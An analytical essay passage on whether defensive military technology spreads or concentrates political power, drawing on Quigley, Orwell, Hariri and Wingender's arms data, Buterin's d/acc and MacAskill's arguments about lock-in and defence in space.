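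Chiefs governed the Basotho, and the Boers shared political rights among white men while denying them to the African majority, so neither society was a democracy in the modern sense. Cheap weapons seem to have spread power only among the people who had them, and sometimes helped those people rule everyone else.

The rifle also did not always favor small communities. Faster-firing guns strengthened defenders between 1815 and 1865, and Quigley thought this alone would have let small German and Italian states such as Hanover and Modena survive. But railways and the telegraph let Prussia gather and move its armies quickly enough to win the wars of 1866 and 1870, and most of the German states ended up in a single empire. The rifle therefore belongs in either of the table's upper cells, depending on how armies travel.

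The decades since the Second World War do not fit Quigley's theory, under which tanks and aircraft should have produced large authoritarian political units. Quigley dates the dominance of specialist weapons from 1917 and that of authoritarian politics from 1934. Hitler's conquests fit this pattern, but the United Nations has since grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, counted 120 electoral democracies among 192 countries in 2000. However, Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender have found that modern weapons in rulers' hands make a transition to democracy less likely.

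Quigley, who died in 1977, dismissed many of the new countries as "pseudo-states" that could not defend their borders or police their own people. Some of them could not, but they have survived for decades anyway, so something other than their own weapons must protect them. One explanation, from his own book, is that great powers check each other. Belgium could count on at least one of its three large neighbors for help against the others, while Poland disappeared in the eighteenth century when its neighbors agreed to divide it. Small states can last without strong defenses as long as stronger ones don't cooperate against them.

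### Orwell's rule about cost

George Orwell had already proposed a simpler rule in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper column published in October 1945, two months after the atomic bombing of Japan. He argued that an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

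Orwell's rule doesn't mention defense. A hand grenade is mostly useful for attacking people behind cover, but it counts as democratic because almost anyone can get one. He also says that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", so by his reasoning the common people lose if their rulers find a good defense against rifles.

Orwell worried about a world that was too easy to defend. He expected two or three enormous states to possess the bomb, which would make each of them "unconquerable", and to agree not to use it against one another. They could still threaten people who had no means of retaliating, and the result might be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. The rulers of these states would have the security that supporters of defense want for small communities.

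Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended national sovereignty and the centralized police state, but might equally have plunged the world back into barbarism. His rule therefore doesn't imply that people should want every powerful weapon to be cheap.

He was right that few countries would build the bomb and that those with it would avoid fighting each other directly, but he was too pessimistic about subject peoples. Within thirty years of the column, most European colonies were independent, some of them after wars against much better-equipped armies. Expensive, destructive weapons can be of little use for governing a village. Quigley thought the Americans failed in Vietnam because they killed people without recognizing or breaking up the Viet Cong's organization.

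Orwell and Quigley also differed on what makes a weapon cheap. Orwell looked at how hard it is to make, while Quigley also considered how long it takes to learn. The longbow is easy to make, but English archers practiced for years to use it well in war, so it counts as democratic by Orwell's rule but not by Quigley's. England relied on longbowmen for about two centuries without becoming a democracy, which favors Quigley's rule.

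### The power to hurt

The commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* who credited guns with making peasants politically important goes further than Orwell by preferring cheap offensive weapons to defensive ones. The commenter argues that economic usefulness doesn't protect people, since a slave in a diamond mine produces a great deal of wealth, and that the powerful exploit people whenever they can get away with it.

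Contrary to the usual view of shields, a ruler's better defenses can make his subjects worse off. Suppose a ruler could seize property worth 100 coins from his subjects, but there is an even chance that they would then revolt and do him 300 coins' worth of damage. He would expect to lose 150 coins to revolt, so he leaves the property alone. If he then acquires guards and walls that prevent half the damage, his expected loss falls to 75 coins, and he expects to gain by seizing the property.

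Subjects can have defenses too. If they hide 60 percent of their property, the ruler can seize only 40 coins at an expected cost of 75, so he again has reason to leave them alone. The commenter's argument is therefore a good reason to worry about defenses that only rulers can afford, but not a reason to oppose defenses for everyone else. The two sides also disagree less about rifles than it seems, because a farmer who shoots at a tax collector from his doorway is both sustaining a "No" in Quigley's sense and hurting the powerful in the commenter's.

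Peasants could hurt their lords long before they had guns, but this rarely brought them political rights. People who can overthrow a ruler can easily end up with another of the same kind. Zhu Yuanzhang, who was born into a poor peasant family, joined a rebellion against China's Mongol rulers, founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, and then governed as an autocrat. The Chinese had known about gunpowder for centuries by then, and China remained a monarchy until 1912.

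Wide access to weapons can also lead to civil war. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, rifles were cheap and plentiful, and armed factions fought over the country for years. People could hurt each other as easily as they could hurt the powerful, and many had to seek protection from a militia leader, much as Hobbes would have predicted.

A majority with access to cheap weapons doesn't always get its way, either. In 1890, during Quigley's golden age, Mississippi adopted a constitution designed to stop Black citizens from voting, although they were a majority of the state's population. Many of them owned guns, but their opponents controlled the state government and its militia, and had used organized violence for years to keep Black voters away from the polls. Quigley listed organization and morale alongside weapons as elements of force, and in Mississippi they seem to have mattered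 more than the low price of guns.

Economic usefulness can bring political power when people are free to withhold their work. In 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament gave it to all adult men, with extra votes for the wealthier and better educated. The strike involved some violence, so fear may have played a part. Still, the workers had leverage mainly because the country's factories and mines could not run without them. The commenter's slave lacks that leverage because he can't refuse to dig.

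### Armies that needed everyone

A ruler may also depend on ordinary people to fight for him, which gives them bargaining power even if they never threaten him. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that rulers granted political rights when they needed many citizens to fight and had no easier way to find soldiers. Rulers also needed money, so the wealthy could demand protection for their property in the same bargain.

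Ancient Athens is a difficult case for any rule based on cost. Its main warship, the trireme, cost roughly 6,000 days of a skilled worker's pay, far above Quigley's limit for an amateur weapon. But each ship needed about 170 rowers, mostly from the poorer classes. An anonymous Athenian writer of the fifth century BCE, who disliked democracy, conceded that the poor deserved their influence because they rowed the ships. An expensive weapon can therefore spread power if it takes many willing people to operate it.

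Railways played a major part in making mass armies possible in modern Europe. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to live largely off the surrounding land. This helped Napoleon's armies move fast, but an army of a million men would soon have starved.

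Onorato and colleagues compared countries' wartime armies before and after 1859, when France first made major military use of railways. After that date, the share of the population under arms was about 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, as missiles and other weapons let armies strike accurately from far away, the share fell by about the same amount. Each additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference across the great powers. Leaving out the First World War hardly changed the pattern, but leaving out both world wars did change it, so the results depend partly on those two wars.

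These findings weaken the claim that cheap guns alone made ordinary men important. Railways, which were among the most expensive things built in the nineteenth century, made a farmer with a rifle more valuable to his government by carrying him, his food and his ammunition to the front.

The study also found that democracies at war mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers, after allowing for wealth, population and several other differences. Onorato and colleagues read this as some evidence that political rights help a state raise soldiers. It can't confirm the bargain that Ferejohn and Rosenbluth describe, in which states grant rights because they need soldiers.

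The dates give the bargain mixed support. Britain's reform of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 who had served in the war. Several other countries widened the vote around the same time. But France had adopted universal male suffrage in 1848, before railways made armies larger, and Britain had extended the vote three times in the nineteenth century while it had a volunteer army. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no national parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union later raised one of the largest armies in history under a dictatorship.

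Mass service may equalize people without giving them control of the government. Onorato and colleagues mention the Chinese Communist army of the 1940s, whose soldiers fought while land reform was abolishing the landlords' privileges. Those soldiers gained equal standing with former landlords but not free elections.

Women's suffrage is also hard to explain by military service. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without having fought in a mass army. Switzerland, where women got the vote much later, fits that explanation much better. Its army was a militia of male citizens who kept their rifles at home. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, men traditionally carried a sword or dagger to the open-air assembly as proof of their right to vote. Linking political rights to weapons gave ordinary men there a voice, but also a reason to exclude everyone who didn't bear arms.

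Mass armies declined after 1970, yet democracy spread to Spain, Portugal, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Latin America and Eastern Europe over the next thirty years, which suggests that mass armies were not essential to it. Even specialist weapons such as tanks need crews, who can refuse to use them. In the Philippines in 1986, crowds blocked the tanks of President Ferdinand Marcos, and the soldiers did not fire on the crowds.

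This last protection could disappear if governments replace human soldiers with drones and robots that carry out orders people would balk at. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, raises this concern. One commenter replies that machines are poor at occupying a country, because a government that wants to draw wealth from a population has to persuade it to cooperate. Quigley similarly argued that guns and bombs can kill people who refuse an order but can't easily make them obey it, which is why police carry batons. But a government that only wants to secure a few mines, or is willing to kill or expel the inhabitants, needs less cooperation from them.

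### Did the weapons come first?

Historians have often objected to explaining political systems by weapons, as in a well-known dispute over the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), Lynn White argued that stirrups let Frankish horsemen charge with a lance without falling off. Rulers then gave land to warriors who could afford to fight this way, and feudal society developed around them. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied the next year that the evidence for the timing was thin and that White had attributed far too much to a single device. As White acknowledged, other peoples had the stirrup without developing feudalism.

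Castles may have broken up kingdoms, as Quigley believed, but lords were also able to build them because royal authority was already failing. Where a king was strong, castles could help him centralize. After 1066 the Normans built several hundred in England to control the conquered population, and two centuries later Edward I built others to secure his conquest of Wales.

Very different governments have also relied on the same weapons. Athens and Sparta both fielded citizen infantry with spears and heavy shields. Athens let its poorer male citizens vote and hold most offices, while the Spartans used their military skill to dominate the helots, an unfree population that far outnumbered them. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and asks why democracy didn't follow. Quigley's explanation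 for guns is that they remained expensive and hard to use for more than four hundred years, but that doesn't apply to pikes.

Another commenter on the post suggests that soldiers gain political influence when they are skilled enough to be hard to replace and numerous enough to demand a vote. This conflicts with Quigley's idea that easy-to-use weapons favor democracy. Both could be right about different situations. An easy-to-use weapon helps people resist their government because anyone can use it. But soldiers bargaining with a government that needs them do better if it can't train replacements in a few weeks.

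Quigley acknowledged some of these difficulties, writing that his chronology concentrated on the West and that most of history lay in transitional phases. He also allowed for a delay between new weapons and new politics. In his dates, the delay is 500 years for the first change, then 100, 50, 50 and 17. Communication did become faster, as he says, but a theory that allows such different delays can fit almost any sequence of events. With only five changes, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

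Rulers can also decide who gets to keep cheap weapons. By the 1580s Japan had suffered more than a century of civil war, and swords, spears and guns were common in its villages. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had risen from humble origins through military service, ordered officials to confiscate the peasants' weapons. He told the peasants that the metal would be made into nails and bolts for a great Buddhist temple, which would benefit them in the next life. Weapons were still cheap and easy to use, but from then on the right to carry them belonged mainly to a hereditary class of warriors.

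## Do strong defenses also protect rulers from their own people?

In his edict of 1588, Hideyoshi also gave a more practical reason than the temple for disarming the peasants. He said that weapons in the villages made taxes harder to collect and encouraged uprisings. Collecting swords was a defensive measure for Hideyoshi because it made his rule easier to maintain, but it took away the peasants' best defense against him.

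Cases like this lead to the entrenchment objection in its domestic form.

1. Defense helps whoever holds something against whoever tries to take it.
2. In most of the world, states organize defense, and a ruler or a small group controls the state's forces.
3. A ruler can lose power to a foreign army, to rivals inside the country or to a popular revolt.
4. Anything that makes his position cheaper to hold against these threats tends to keep him in power longer, however he governs.
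5. Easier defense therefore helps tyrants as well as free communities, and nobody can simply assume that it helps the free communities more.

Foreign armies sometimes remove terrible governments. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and within two weeks drove the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people, out of the capital. A few months later, Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. If Cambodia and Uganda had been as hard to invade as Switzerland, both regimes would probably have lasted longer. But both had attacked their neighbors first, and a tyrant who leaves his neighbors alone is less likely to provoke an invasion. Foreign armies also crush reform. In 1968 Soviet-led forces occupied Czechoslovakia to stop a liberalization begun by its own communist government, and a better-defended Czechoslovakia might have kept its reforms. Since protection from invasion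 can help or hurt a country's people, it is less worrying than protecting rulers from revolt, which works directly against the people.

### Who is the attacker?

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to take something with how hard it is to keep it, so we can assess it only after specifying what that thing is and who holds it. An uprising involves at least two such things. Protesters who surround a palace are trying to take the government from the ruler, while police who break into the protesters' homes that night are trying to take their liberty. The same armored car is a defensive weapon when it guards the palace gate and an offensive weapon when the police use it to raid the homes.

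Buterin defines attack broadly, as anything people feel a need to react to. The ruler and the protesters both feel that need, so each can call the other the attacker, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

Governments can present controls on their own people as defenses against outsiders. East Germany officially called the Berlin Wall the "Anti-Fascist Protection Rampart", though its guards shot people trying to leave. China's leaders describe control over their country's internet as a matter of sovereignty, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), many experts regard that position as a thinly veiled attempt to impose oppressive policies on Chinese citizens. Internet filters do help a government keep out foreign material, but they also make it harder for citizens to read what they like.

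Nielsen expected it to be very tricky to classify technologies as defensive or offensive. He noted that many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. He also said that a simple rule that saving lives is defensive and killing is offensive fails, because a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. He thought it was often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but conceded that people who spread falsehoods often sincerely believe they are helping. Rulers can also sincerely believe that repression helps their people.

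It is more useful to keep the two struggles separate, because a technology's effect on how hard it is to remove a ruler may differ greatly from its effect on how hard it is for the ruler to coerce people.

### Better-armed autocrats

The best evidence on how a ruler's military advantage over the population affects politics comes from *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023), which traces the spread of 29 military technologies through all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. Hariri and Wingender chose weapons that a government could use against its own people, from muskets and machine guns to tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters.

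These weapons changed greatly over the period. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), a skilled soldier in the early nineteenth century could fire a musket two or three times a minute and hit a target at most 75 meters away. During the Arab Spring, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters.

Richer countries tend to have better weapons and also democratize more often, so a simple comparison could hide the effect of the weapons. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender therefore compare autocracies at similar levels of income. They report that autocracies with arms more advanced than the median were half as likely to democratize as those with less advanced arms.

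They estimated that the annual chance of democratizing differed by about 1.3 percentage points between the best-armed and worst-armed autocracies. This difference adds up over time. If one group of autocracies had a 2.6 percent chance of democratizing each year and another had 1.3 percent, about 55 percent of the first group would become democracies within thirty years, compared with 32 percent of the second.

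Popular uprisings seem to account for much of the difference. They contributed to two in three successful democratizations during the period. In *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) studied the start of resistance movements since the end of the nineteenth century. Where the ruler's weapons were less advanced than the median autocracy's, after adjusting for income and other differences, democratization was 15 percentage points more likely a year after resistance began. Where the weapons were more advanced, resistance made little or no measurable difference.

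This pattern could arise even if the weapons had no effect, because a ruler who is determined to stay in power may both buy more tanks and resist reform in other ways. To address this, Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's weapons from those of other countries, giving more weight to nearby ones. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. If a country's neighbors buy tanks, it will probably buy some soon, regardless of how determined its ruler is to stay in power. They then estimated the effect of this predictable part of the country's arsenal.

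A neighbor's tanks are a valid instrument only if they affect a country's chance of democracy solely through the country's own weapons. They could also affect it by leading to war or disrupting trade, but Hariri and Wingender found no correlation between their instrument and income, trade, wars or military disputes. Democracy might also spread between neighbors by example. If so, weapons that keep one dictator in power would also discourage people next door, and the method could exaggerate the effect of a country's own arsenal.

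Sen, Maitra and Cameron (*A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, 2023) reran the analysis with the original data and code. In one test, they gave recent technologies more weight, so that in 2000 a weapon adopted in 1999 counted a hundred times as much as one adopted in 1900. In others, they left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main estimates stayed about the same size, although some became less certain with the new weights.

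The instrument did less well in its checks. Sen and colleagues shuffled its values at random 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version was as closely related to income, trade, wars or disputes as the real one. For each of the four, no more than 21 of the 1,000 shuffles were, which suggests that the instrument is related to them. But the test was rough, because shuffling breaks up the similarity between neighboring countries and between successive years, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence for these relationships. Sen and colleagues said that a more thorough version would have taken about ten days of computing. The link between advanced weapons and fewer democratizations therefore looks solid, and the case that the weapons are the cause is good but less secure.

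Advanced weapons also made other kinds of regime change less likely, except for military coups. This exception matters because the crew and officers who control a tank may turn it on the ruler. Hariri and Wingender suggest that better equipment makes an army more able to seize power but less inclined to. The political scientist Samuel Huntington once recommended new tanks and planes as "toys" to keep soldiers happy.

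The 2025 dataset extends the record to 2023 and adds armed drones. Since 1816, democratization has been twice as common in the less-armed half of autocracies as in the better-armed half. Most of the gap comes from the years before the Second World War and after 1989. During the Cold War, support from a superpower may have mattered more to a ruler's survival than his own arsenal. The new data show how quickly governments are acquiring armed drones, but the analysis of resistance movements ends in 2019, too early to show much about how drones affect them.

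Hariri and Wingender also cite a finding by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo that countries with more soldiers per inhabitant are less likely to move to democracy. This is some evidence against the theory that rulers who need large armies have to share power with ordinary people. A large army may give its soldiers bargaining power in a foreign war and still be very good at breaking up demonstrations.

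### What the weapons data say about defense

These weapons are mostly offensive in wars between states, so the results show what happens when a ruler has an advantage at home, not what defensive technology does in general. Hariri and Wingender deliberately left out missile defenses and other weapons without offensive uses. In the 103 wars between states that they examined, the country that started the war won 89 percent of the time when its arms were more advanced than its opponent's and 50 percent of the time when they were less advanced.

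Supporters of d/acc could even cite the study in their favor, since weapons that help one country attack another also seem to help rulers stay in power. A direct test of the entrenchment objection would compare autocrats who have strong external defenses, such as fortified borders or a nuclear deterrent, with similar autocrats who don't.

The data also suggest how external defenses might *weaken* a government's hold on its people. Countries adopted a new weapon about three years sooner if a neighbor had adopted it within a decade of its first use anywhere, and about two and a half years sooner if they fought a war in that decade. If governments buy tanks largely because they fear their neighbors, a country that felt safe behind defenses useless for attack would have less reason to buy tanks, and its ruler would have fewer to use against the public. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949, kept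 only the small arms of its police, and has remained a democracy. But it is one small country, and its democratic traditions are older than that decision.

Governments also tend to get new equipment before their citizens do. Hariri and Wingender, in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, describe a "coercive imbalance" outside Western Europe. In Western Europe, the industrial growth that produced better weapons also produced a middle class able to demand political rights. Elsewhere, rulers could import the weapons long before their societies industrialized. Many countries that were centuries behind Western Europe in economic and social development were only decades behind in arms. Hariri and Wingender found that this imbalance led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies.

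States can get the same head start from purely protective inventions, even ones that anyone may buy. In 1779 the British navy first ordered copper sheathing, which protects wooden hulls from shipworm, for large warships. By 1786 every ship in the navy had it, compared with 3 percent of the merchant ships registered at Lloyd's of London. Thirty years later, the merchant figure had risen only to 18 percent. The navy could equip its whole fleet with one decision, while each shipowner had to decide separately whether copper was worth the money.

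### Ruling with fewer people

Weapons protect a ruler only if people are willing to use them, but advanced weapons reduce the number of people he needs. Suppose only 500 of an army's 10,000 soldiers would fire on a crowd. The ruler falls if holding the capital takes 2,000 soldiers with rifles, but stays in power if 300 soldiers with armored vehicles and helicopters can do it.

Buterin fears that AI could take this much further. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin argues that distance used to limit what a central government could control, until modern transport weakened that limit and made the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible. Officials still could not watch everybody, but automated surveillance might let them. Buterin points out that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that similar methods could let a political elite of 500, or a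 board of five, control an entire country.

He gave 80,000 Hours an example from Russia. The authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants, and knock on their doors at two in the morning, days or months later. Protesters in a large crowd are fairly safe because the police can't arrest them all at once, but they lose this safety if the police can find them at home afterwards.

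Buterin also fears robot armies, because they would remove a restraint on rulers, the risk that soldiers will refuse orders. He imagines a dictator with such an army getting drunk at ten in the evening, losing his temper over insults on social media at eleven, and launching an invasion before midnight. Nielsen admitted that he had largely missed this point, and agreed that even dictators need some consent from the people they govern, especially in a war lasting months or years.

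Robots might also end the coup exception that Hariri and Wingender found, since a machine that obeyed only the ruler would never join a plot against him. The engineers who programmed and repaired the robots still might, but the ruler would depend on a few hundred technicians instead of thousands of soldiers, and could more easily pay or watch them all.

Surveillance has weaknesses of its own. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a system for rating people by risk needs a threshold for treating someone as a threat. If the threshold is low, the government catches more of its opponents but also harasses innocent people and provokes a backlash. If it is high, the government misses real threats.

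Suppose a city of a million people contains 1,000 opposition organizers. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will identify 900 organizers and nearly 10,000 innocent people. A stricter setting that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent would identify about 1,000 innocent people but might miss half the organizers. But better technology can reduce both kinds of error, and a government with enough loyal security forces may not mind a backlash against these mistakes. In *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, Cevallos (2025) judges that authoritarian governments already have a significant advantage over activists, who often lack the resources and training to use AI themselves.

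All these systems make it cheaper for a ruler to hold on to power, so they count as defense under the cost ratio. Buterin treats them as some of the worst things technology could produce, so he needs a way to separate the defenses he wants from those he fears.

### Buterin's reply

When 80,000 Hours asked Buterin in 2024 who disagreed with d/acc, he mentioned two main criticisms but not entrenchment. Some people doubted that anyone would pay for d/acc, and others thought it would come too late if powerful AI was only five years away.

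Buterin does reply to this in *d/acc*. He asks for defense like Switzerland's, not like a feudal lord's, and rejects defense under central control. His examples of failures by central authorities come from Covid. He writes that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, but his general point doesn't depend on it. If a single authority operates a defense, everyone suffers when that authority makes a mistake or abuses its position.

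He is also wary of military technology, where the entrenchment objection is strongest. He told 80,000 Hours that someone might start working on weapons because of the war in Ukraine and a year later see something completely different happening in Gaza. He would rather build things that keep people safe without assuming the right side is in charge.

This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but it may make the political claim true by definition. If "defense" covers only defenses that don't concentrate power, then "defense favors decentralization" is no longer a claim about defense in general, and no castle or police state could count as evidence against it.

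An engineer can look for inventions that favor both defense and decentralization without assuming that the two are linked, so the d/acc program itself is not circular. But Buterin does believe in an "inherent tie" between them, and excluding castles makes that belief harder to test. His favorite examples, Switzerland and Zomia, can't be used to test it either, because he chose them knowing how they had turned out.

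### Telling the two kinds apart in advance

The claim would have content again if people could identify Swiss-type defenses before they knew the political results. The two struggles in an uprising suggest a test: a defense is Swiss-type if it protects people from a ruler's coercion more than it protects him from removal, and castle-type if the opposite is true. The entries below are rough judgments for a country with a single ruler, or a district with a single lord.

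| Technology | Removing the ruler becomes | Coercing the people becomes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lord's stone castle | Much harder | Easier, since his men have a safe base | Castle |
| Combat helicopters | Much harder | Easier | Castle |
| A rifle in every home | Easier | Much harder | Swiss |
| A missile shield over the capital | No harder for the people, though harder for foreign powers | No harder | Neither |
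| Air filters in schools | No harder | No harder | Neither |

Helicopters and castles can both protect rulers from their own people, although helicopters are weapons of attack and castles are fortifications. Air filters don't entrench rulers this way, but they don't directly spread power either. If they make a society freer, they do so by giving its government fewer reasons to impose health rules.

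People could fill in such a table for a new technology by asking practical questions about it:

- *Who can afford it?* Hariri and Wingender think Orwell's rule about cheap and expensive weapons fits their results, and anyone can check a price long before the political effects appear. The test should be what a household, or a town sharing the cost, can pay.
- *How many people have to cooperate to run it?* A defense that needs thousands of willing operators gives them a chance to refuse. One that a few hundred people can run does not give the public much of a say.
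- *Does it work against its supplier?* A lock protects a tenant from burglars even if the landlord keeps a spare key, but it doesn't protect him from the landlord.
- *Who gets it first, and can the ruler take it away?* The British navy had copper sheathing decades before most merchants did, and Hideyoshi's officials collected weapons that peasants already owned.

The answers have to describe what people can do in practice. Nielsen argues that technology gives control to the people who make it, even when the design is public. He could in principle rewrite his open-source web browser, but in practice he has to use what the developers give him.

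Buterin has suggested something similar for software projects. According to ForkLog, he thinks every serious project should have a "decentralization model" alongside its business model, explaining how it will keep power from concentrating. His example is Lido, a service that pools users' holdings of Ethereum's currency to help run the network. Lido controlled 24 percent of all the currency committed to running the network, but Buterin considered it no threat because it had many independent operators and spread decisions among its members. Outsiders can examine a plan like this before a project grows large, but they would still have to find out whether a few people control most of the operators.

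Historians could also test the questions on past defenses. One group could score old defenses on price, operators and so on without knowing which country used them or what happened there, and another could check whether the scores predicted where power spread. Data on rulers' weapons already exist, but a matching record of what ordinary people had, such as private guns and town walls, would be harder to assemble. If defenses with Swiss-type scores led to concentrated power about as often as castles did, Buterin's claim would be wrong even in its narrower form.

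The scores would also depend on which people the table is about. Uri's armed citizens were a defense against any lord who tried to rule them, but they also put down a revolt in the Leventina, a valley Uri ruled. The same weapons were therefore Swiss-type for the men of Uri and castle-type for the people of the Leventina.

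## Could lasting defenses freeze an unequal distribution of power?

The canton of Uri lost control of the Leventina valley because French armies overran Switzerland in 1798. If the Swiss had had defenses that no army could break, the people of the valley would have had to wait for Uri to free them. A lasting defense could preserve relations between peoples as they stood when it took effect.

The philosopher William MacAskill develops this worry in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. He is answering people who think that, unless humanity dies out, nothing anyone does today can predictably affect the very distant future, because later events will erase the effects. He thinks strong defense is one of several things that could make the effects last, but he isn't arguing against d/acc.

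### A last change in the balance

MacAskill observes that conquest has been an important source of political change. Strong defense could end conquest. In the past, conquest always became possible again because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches.

MacAskill thinks advanced technology might end this alternation. Once a society had discovered essentially everything it could, a condition he calls technological maturity, no one could invent a new weapon to overcome existing defenses. If defense had the advantage up to and at that point, it could keep it indefinitely. Whoever held territory and resources at the start could then keep them, so the starting distribution would matter enormously. He leaves open whether this would be good or bad overall.

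At technological maturity, the balance between attack and defense would stop changing, but it might favor attack. In that case, the strongest power might conquer the rest and rule permanently. MacAskill's argument therefore needs some reason to expect that defense would have the advantage.

He prefers the definition of "lock-in" from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable before then and the range of likely outcomes is much narrower afterward. A locked-in world may keep changing, as long as its eventual direction is largely settled.

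Besides outside enemies, a regime faces threats from within, because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and officials mutiny. MacAskill also draws on *AGI and Lock-in* to explain how a regime could deal with these internal threats using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can do. The regime would give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, along with control of the police and army. It would store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goal. MacAskill compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they had meant by the American constitution.

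A single country could do this without ruling the world, but the arrangement would last only if the country kept its share of global power. Strong defense would let many more regimes keep theirs, including small and unpleasant ones that their neighbors would otherwise absorb.

A regime might make itself permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure themselves for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Its chance of success depends on how quickly the risk of falling shrinks. A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in every period will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of surviving forever. But if the chance shrinks more slowly, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11 to 1 in 12 and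 so on, the regime is certain to fall eventually.

### Who gets the stars?

MacAskill's main candidate for a permanent defensive advantage is the settlement of space. He gives his reasons in a footnote to the version of the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. An aggressor would have to move its forces across many light-years, and the defender would probably see them coming long before they arrived. The aggressor's view of its target would be years out of date, so the defender could make itself hard to hit from a distance by moving things around at random. The defender could also surround its star system with dust, because a ship traveling at close to the speed of light sets off a small nuclear explosion whenever it hits a speck. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy everything worth taking. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems favor defense,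 but he isn't confident.

Beren Millidge reached a similar conclusion about war between galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagined two equally advanced civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. Assuming nothing can travel faster than light, he judged that the attacker would have to use far more matter and energy than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain.

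Millidge gives one reason in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Invading ships must carry the fuel they need to slow down when they arrive. If a ship needs nine tons of fuel to stop each ton of soldiers and equipment, the attacker has to accelerate ten tons at home for every ton that reaches the enemy, while the defender has all its industry close at hand.

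Millidge makes exceptions for an attacker who hates the other civilization enough to attack at a net loss, and for a young civilization that hasn't yet prepared its defenses. He also warns that he isn't a physicist. In the discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether good values can survive competition, one commenter put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent.

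Millidge's two galaxies are about the same size, so his conclusion doesn't show that a small settlement would be safe from a much larger one. His argument also depends on enormous distances, which don't exist within the solar system. Light takes at most about 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current advances in weapons, maneuvering and tracking favor attackers in space. If he is right, the first stage of settlement could take place while attack is still easy, and its winners could then spread to places where defense is easy.

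Once star systems are safe from attack, the way people first divide them up could matter for as long as civilization lasts. MacAskill considers several possibilities:

- *Finders keepers.* Whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins take essentially everything and keep it.
- *An auction.* The richest bidders buy the most, and may turn a temporary economic lead into a permanent one.
- *An agreed principle.* This could avoid both problems, but people might choose a bad principle. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time, for instance, would give nothing to people born a year later.

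Owners could trade or give away stars afterward, but trade doesn't usually close a gap in wealth. Someone who trades their only star for something of similar value is still much poorer than someone with a million stars.

The division could also happen quickly. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A power with a brief lead could therefore claim a great deal before its rivals started.

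### Outgrowing the neighbors

Defense stops one power from seizing what another has, but it doesn't stop one from growing faster. Suppose two powers start with equal output and grow at 3 percent and 30 percent a year. Three percent is ordinary growth for a large economy, and Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, uses 30 percent as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy. After twenty years, the slower power's output is 1.8 times its original size and the faster one's is 190 times. Without any war, the slower power's share of their combined output has fallen from half to less than 1 percent, even though it is richer than before and has lost no territory.

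A gap of this size would eventually defeat most defenses too. If both powers spend the same share of their output on arms, a cost ratio of 5 protects the slower-growing one for only about seven years. A ratio of 100 protects it for just under twenty, and each further tenfold increase adds about ten years. A defense would last only if adding attackers gave no advantage, as on the fully manned front in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

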